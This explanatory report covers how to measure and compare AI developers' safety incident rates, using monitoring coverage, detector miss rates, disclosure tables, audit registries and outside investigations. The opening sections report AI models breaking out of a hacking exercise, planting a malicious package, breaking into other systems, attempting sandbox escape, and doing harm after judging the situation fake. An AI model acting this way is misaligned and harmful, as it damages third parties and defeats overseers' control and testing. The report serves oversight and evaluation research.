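After Claude Mythos 5 broke out of a hacking exercise and published a malicious software package, Anthropic built a simulation of similar events and tested its other models in it. The models could complete the task only by going outside the permitted targets. An AI auditor simulated the internet. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into someone else's system. In a separate set of ordinary coding tasks, it counted attempts to escape the sandbox, the closed environment where a model is supposed to work.

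| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |

With 150 runs, the gap between 82% and roughly 30% is too large to be luck, but the gap between 33% and 31% could easily be. The models also rank differently on the two tests. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than the newest models in the hacking exercise and much worse in the coding tasks, so an overall ranking would depend on the weight given to each kind of work.

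A low rate in one dangerous situation doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company in four runs of an earlier exercise, yet it had a lower rate in the simulation than two newer models with no such incident on record. The real attack happened because the model confused that company with a fictional one of nearly the same name, but Anthropic modelled the simulation mainly on other incidents.

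Anthropic is cautious about applying the percentages outside the simulation. The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users create the conditions for these actions, such as an impossible task with unclear limits. For both reasons, multiplying 82% by the number of Claude sessions would not give a valid forecast of incidents.

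Whenever the models did severe harm, they had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. This gives little reassurance that they would be harmless in the real world, because Mythos 5 also called its surroundings a simulation during the original incident, when they were real.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the real incidents to other models. Opus 5 always held back when it took over just before Mythos 5's harmful step, but almost never when it took over from an unreleased research model. Each replay started after another model had made the earlier decisions and covered only one more turn. Opus 5 might never have reached either point by itself, so the results don't measure how often it would start such attacks.

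The tests also left out safeguards that customers would normally have. Anthropic found that its commercial filters against hacking would have blocked all three incidents it studied in detail, and that the separate filter in its coding product would have blocked two of them. Testing without these filters is useful to anyone planning to run a model without them, as Anthropic did, but it overstates the danger to most customers.

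Anthropic's tests before release did not predict the incident, because none had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such tests, and it also trains models on impossible tasks, rewarding them for stopping. This training may well make the models safer, but better scores on impossible hacking exercises will now be weaker evidence of safety in general, since the models have practised something similar.

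### Combining test rates with field rates

Test rates and field rates have different faults, so an analyst can learn more by comparing them than from either alone. For one kind of risky situation, the link between them is:

expected incidents = sessions × share with the risky situation × test failure rate × share that safeguards let through

Suppose A's and B's agents cause incidents only when they can't finish a job without exceeding their permissions, and this situation arises in 1 in 10,000 agent sessions at both companies. A shared test measures how often each model exceeds its permissions in that situation.

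| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 10 million | 80 million |
| Sessions with the risky situation | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Model oversteps in the shared test | 40% | 50% |
| Safeguards let through | 100% | 60% |
| Expected incidents | 400 | 2,400 |
| Expected incidents per million sessions | 40 | 30 |

A has the better model, but B's service is safer because B's safeguards stop two fifths of its model's mistakes. An engineer choosing a model to run behind their own safeguards should therefore prefer A's, while a customer buying the finished product should prefer B's. If there are several kinds of risky situation, the analyst would repeat the calculation for each one and add the results, which weights the test rates by each developer's own mix of situations.

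The analyst then compares the expected number of incidents with the published number. If A's monitoring finds 45% of its incidents and B's finds 90%, as in the earlier example, A will publish 180 and B 2,160. Those counts are 45% and 90% of what the test predicts. A's shortfall could mean that its monitoring misses incidents, that it has safeguards the analyst doesn't know about, that its agents meet the situation less often, or that its model behaves worse in tests than in real work.

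The analyst can check these explanations separately. Running the test on the finished product would reveal hidden safeguards, and searching a sample of logs would show how often the situation arises. The most useful check is to read the sessions where it did arise, because about 400 of the 1,000 such sessions at A should contain an incident, compared with 1 in 25,000 of all A's agent sessions.

If the analyst ignored the safeguards, the test would predict 4,000 incidents at B, and B's published 2,160 would be only 54% of that. B would seem to have missed the other 1,840, when it had actually prevented most of them.

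A difficult test can be a poor guide to real use, even when one company runs both. Williams and colleagues used results from earlier OpenAI models to convert scores on the company's difficult prompts into expected failure rates in real use. For advice on non-violent crime, the failure rate on those prompts fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, which converted to a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.4's real rate was 11.4, only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.2. Replaying ordinary conversations gave a forecast of 12.0.

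The troublesome prompts were even less useful for comparing the models on extremist content, because none of the four models produced any in response. In real use, the rate per 100,000 replies was 0.1 for GPT-5 and 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 for the next three models.

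## What a fair comparison must publish and who can check it

Nearly every correction described so far needs figures that only the developers have, such as how many agent sessions they ran and what share of those a monitor checked. Anyone who compares developers should publish these figures with the result, and someone other than the developers should be able to check them.

### Five conditions for one claim

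Lin and colleagues suggest that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they use operating data to compare AI systems. The contract lists what must be true for the data to support a claim. Evaluators start with the claim because starting with the available data can easily lead them to answer a different question. The table applies the contract's five items to the claim that developer B's agents cause fewer serious incidents than developer A's.

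| Item | What the evaluator must specify | For the claim about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The quality in question, and why the counted events measure it | "Serious" needs a definition, such as harm that nobody can undo within a day |
| Exposure | The opportunities for an event | Agent sessions, since B's agents cause more incidents in total (2,400 against 400) |
| Domain | The uses and conditions that the claim covers | The kinds of job that both companies' agents do, with this year's models |
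| Capture | How each company records and classifies events | B's monitor checks every agent session, while A's checks half |
| Governance | Who has the data, who chose the comparison, and who can repeat it | If B did the analysis, B also decided what counts as serious |

The claim then becomes clumsier but testable: "per million sessions on the same kinds of job, B's current agents cause fewer incidents that nobody can undo within a day, after allowing for missed incidents".

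The contract sets no thresholds for how similar two companies' jobs must be or how many incidents a monitor may miss, so B could complete all five items and still publish a poor comparison. Lin and colleagues developed it from self-driving cars and leave open how well it transfers to other systems. They also advise developers to decide what to record before releasing a product, because the information may be impossible to recover later, and this advice does seem to apply everywhere. If A never logged which agents could reach live databases, no analyst can put those sessions in a separate stratum.

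### Settling for a coarser verdict

Mengesha and colleagues designed a framework for harms where the data are too poor to calculate a reliable rate. It compares two periods to determine only the direction of two trends.

The analyst first writes a question with four parts: the subjects at risk, their opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe (SORT). The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately, using an authoritative source if there is one, a combination of partial sources if not, and expert opinion as a last resort. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Otherwise, the analyst reaches one of four verdicts based on the trends in exposure and harm.

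| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure growing** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure shrinking** | Receding | Concentrating |

A fifth verdict, "unclassifiable", covers trends that are too uncertain or too flat. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams both received this verdict, partly because attackers don't report their failures.

The main worked case covers chatbots and self-harm, in which conversations seeking support tripled between 2024 and 2025 while bad responses grew by two thirds. Nobody counts such conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning and applied it to their own estimate of American chatbot users, which grew from about 34 million a week to 243 million over the two years. They assumed the 0.15% stayed constant, so the number of conversations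 tripled only because the number of users grew. They also assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level. (Mengesha and colleagues invert this division, printing it as 3/1.7.) The verdict was Mitigating, with medium confidence. In their simulation, 58.6% of cases were Mitigating and 9.8% were Escalating, so improvement was about six times as likely as deterioration. The other 31.6% were unclassifiable because the data supported neither verdict.

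The percentages of bad responses come from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, so they probably overstate how often chatbots fail in ordinary ones. This matters less for a trend than for a rate, because an overstatement that is the same in both years cancels out. Errors would not cancel out in a comparison of A with B, whose monitors miss different shares of incidents.

The verdict also depends on whether the analyst asks about agents, chats or all sessions. Suppose A grows from 100 million sessions to 120 million in a year, its agent share rises from 10% to 30%, and its incident rates fall to B's. A's agents are Mitigating, because agent sessions rise from 10 million to 36 million while their incident rate falls from 40 per million to 30. A's chats are Receding, because both their number and their incident rate fall. But A's sessions overall are Escalating, because the crude rate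 rises from 5.8 per million to 9.7.

### A minimum disclosure table

A developer could fit most of what an analyst needs on one page. The table below is filled in for A and B, using their true incident rates from earlier examples and some new invented details.

| Item | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | An unauthorised action or a harmful reply; serious if nobody can undo the harm within a day | Same as A |
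| Exposure by stratum | 90 million chats, 10 million agent sessions | 20 million chats, 80 million agent sessions |
| Share monitored | All chats, half of agent sessions (chosen at random) | All sessions |
| Detector errors on a shared audited sample | Missed 20 of 200 known incidents; flagged 100 of 100,000 harmless sessions | Same as A |
| Confirmed incidents in chats | 162 minor, 0 serious | 18 minor, 0 serious |
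| Confirmed incidents in agent sessions | 174 minor, 6 serious | 2,106 minor, 54 serious |
| Refused agent jobs | 300,000 (3% of requests) | 400,000 (0.5% of requests) |
| Changes since the last report | Monitored share of agent sessions cut from 100% to 50%; published agent rate fell from 36 to 18 per million | Near misses moved to a separate count; last year's figures restated |

A reader can use the monitoring and detector rows to correct the published agent rates of 18 per million for A and 27 for B to the true rates of 40 and 30. The last row also shows that A's published rate halved because A halved its monitoring.

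The evidence that B's agents cause fewer serious incidents is weaker. After the same correction, A has 1.33 serious agent incidents per million sessions and B has 0.75. But A's figure is based on only six incidents, and its 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 2.9, while B's runs from 0.6 to 1.0. If the two companies' agents were equally safe, A would still have at least six serious incidents about one time in seven by chance. B can fairly say that its agents cause fewer incidents per session, but it doesn't yet have enough evidence to say this about serious ones.

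The correction also requires A to choose the monitored half at random, because otherwise the other half could be riskier. The detectors must catch serious incidents as often as minor ones, so the shared sample needs enough serious cases to test this. A also refused a larger share of agent jobs, and if those were the riskiest ones, B's advantage on comparable work is larger than it appears from the rates.

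The row for changes should include changes of interpretation. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three break-ins involving six runs. In August, it found overlooked transcripts that raised the totals to four break-ins and seven runs. Its explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after further study it attributed them partly to the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. An analyst who sorted incidents by cause would have to reclassify them.

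### Who could hold the data

The developers have the best data and the strongest interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude them, since nobody else could supply the exposure figures, but recommend outside audits and independent replication. A regulator could compel developers to hand over data, but under current laws, states collect incident reports without the matching exposure figures and publish only anonymised totals.

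An outside investigator can see more than a regulator usually does, but the developer sets the terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms for investigating the Hugging Face breach. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the first set.

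METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in the future affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. This pressure would probably be greater if METR had to say that one company was less safe than another.

One investigator can work with several companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models for a May 2026 report, which documented 44 incidents. According to METR's list of publications, its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and, with Redwood Research, three weeks attacking OpenAI's, and found new weaknesses in both. If they had planted the same incidents at both companies, they could have filled in the detector row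 of the disclosure table.

Heart surgeons have a more permanent arrangement, a registry run by the Society of Thoracic Surgeons that covers more than 97% of heart surgery in the United States, according to *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Adult Cardiac Surgery Database* (2025). Hospitals use standard definitions and train staff to enter the data, and researchers have checked the registry against Medicare's billing records for missing operations and deaths, as *Insulin Use and Clinical Outcomes in Patients Undergoing Coronary Artery Bypass* explains.

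STS selected 10% of sites for independent audit in 2025. In a typical audit of adult heart surgery, an outside firm checks 125 variables in each of 20 cases. STS explains that the firm also compares the operating room's log with the cases the hospital submitted for a randomly chosen three-month period, which can reveal operations the hospital left out. According to STS News (2022), hospitals should be more than 98% accurate on deaths and major complications. STS's *Data Manager Guidance* requires a surgeon who wants to exclude an exceptionally risky patient to apply before the operation, so nobody can exclude a patient because the patient died.

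AI developers could copy much of this, for example by declaring any exclusions in advance. But 20 sessions would be far too few, because a random 20 of B's agent sessions would contain an incident less than once in a thousand audits. Auditors would need to concentrate on flagged sessions and planted incidents.

Surgeons also treat pooling data and publishing it as separate steps. Public reporting from the registry is voluntary, and about 60% of adult heart surgery programmes in the United States and Canada take part, according to STS. Having the choice probably makes hospitals more willing to join the registry, but it also lets those with poor results keep them private. The Australian and New Zealand registry described in *Can clinical guidelines reduce variation in transfusion practice?* publishes results with codes in place of surgeons' names. This wouldn't work for AI, because readers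 could identify each of five or six developers from its volume of use.

A registry run by an independent body seems the best place for routine counts, provided the law requires developers to take part. Outside investigators are better suited to the few severe incidents where the cause matters more than the count.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's researchers in the OpenAI investigation, wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so outsiders should first produce more evidence instead of certifying the companies' existing claims.

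Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's methods, which they can rarely share privately for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from fast development, could help set standards. Readers could judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The last benefit is particularly important for incident rates. If an auditor published that A checks half of its agent sessions and misses a tenth of the incidents in them, readers could correct A's rate themselves. They might well disagree with the auditor that A's monitoring was adequate, a judgment they would have to trust if the auditor published nothing else.

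Anthropic's agreement with METR is one example of outside access. It lets METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the four break-ins, and it lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR has also called for investigators to be able to run the models involved and search their training data for similar behaviour.

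Readers benefit from such access only if the investigator can publish what it finds. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full transparency impossible, and that readers still have to trust investigators not to lie.

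### Secrets, privacy, lawsuits and cost

Developers may object that the disclosure table would reveal trade secrets. Most of its rows would not help a competitor build a model, but exposure by stratum does show which products are selling. A developer could publish those figures to within 10%. That would put A's agent rate between 36 and 44 per million and B's between 27 and 33, and because these ranges don't overlap, the rates could still be compared. An outsider can also check whether a company is justified in withholding information. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in full and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

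Sharing confidential information with investigators is risky. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions such as using codenames for unreleased models and letting only the researchers evaluating a model see its output. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. The precautions also make comparisons harder, because researchers who have seen one company's transcripts may not be allowed to see another's.

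The audit poses a bigger privacy problem than the table, which contains only counts. Auditors have to read some conversations, but they could do so on the developer's premises, and the shared sample could come from users who consented. Very small strata in the table might still identify someone. It would be better to merge similar strata than to pool data over time, as STS does with 36 months of surgery, because AI models change too quickly.

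Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer. If B publishes 54 serious incidents, lawyers will ask about all 54, and B will have a reason to record fewer next year. A law requiring every developer to publish the same kinds of counts would at least stop honest companies from being the only ones at risk. Legislators could also bar the use of near-miss reports in court. They shouldn't extend that protection to reports of actual harm, because victims would lose evidence they could use in court.

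Monitoring costs more than checking flags. The Next Web reports that OpenAI accepted a 20% increase in computing for new safety monitoring, and that this monitoring did not reveal its agents' activity on the German wiki. Spending on monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for the detector row. Checking all of B's roughly 82,000 agent flags would take about 2,700 hours at two minutes each, which is less than two full-time reviewers work in a year. Smaller developers would find this harder, so a registry could let them check a random sample.

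### A checklist for readers

Readers can use these questions to check any published comparison of AI developers. If the answer to any of the first four is missing, it is safest to ignore the ranking.

- Which events did each developer count, and did they all use the same definition and grouping?
- Does the denominator count opportunities for that harm?
- What share of its use did each developer monitor, and how many known incidents did its detector miss?
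- Did the analyst compare the same kinds of work, using a mix chosen before seeing the results?
- How many incidents are there? With fewer than about 25 at the safer developer, even a doubled rate may be luck.
- Did any developer change its definitions, monitoring, refusals or models since the last report?
- Who supplied the data, who checked it, and could someone else repeat the calculation?
- Does the result concern one kind of job, a whole service or total harm, and is that what the reader needs to know?
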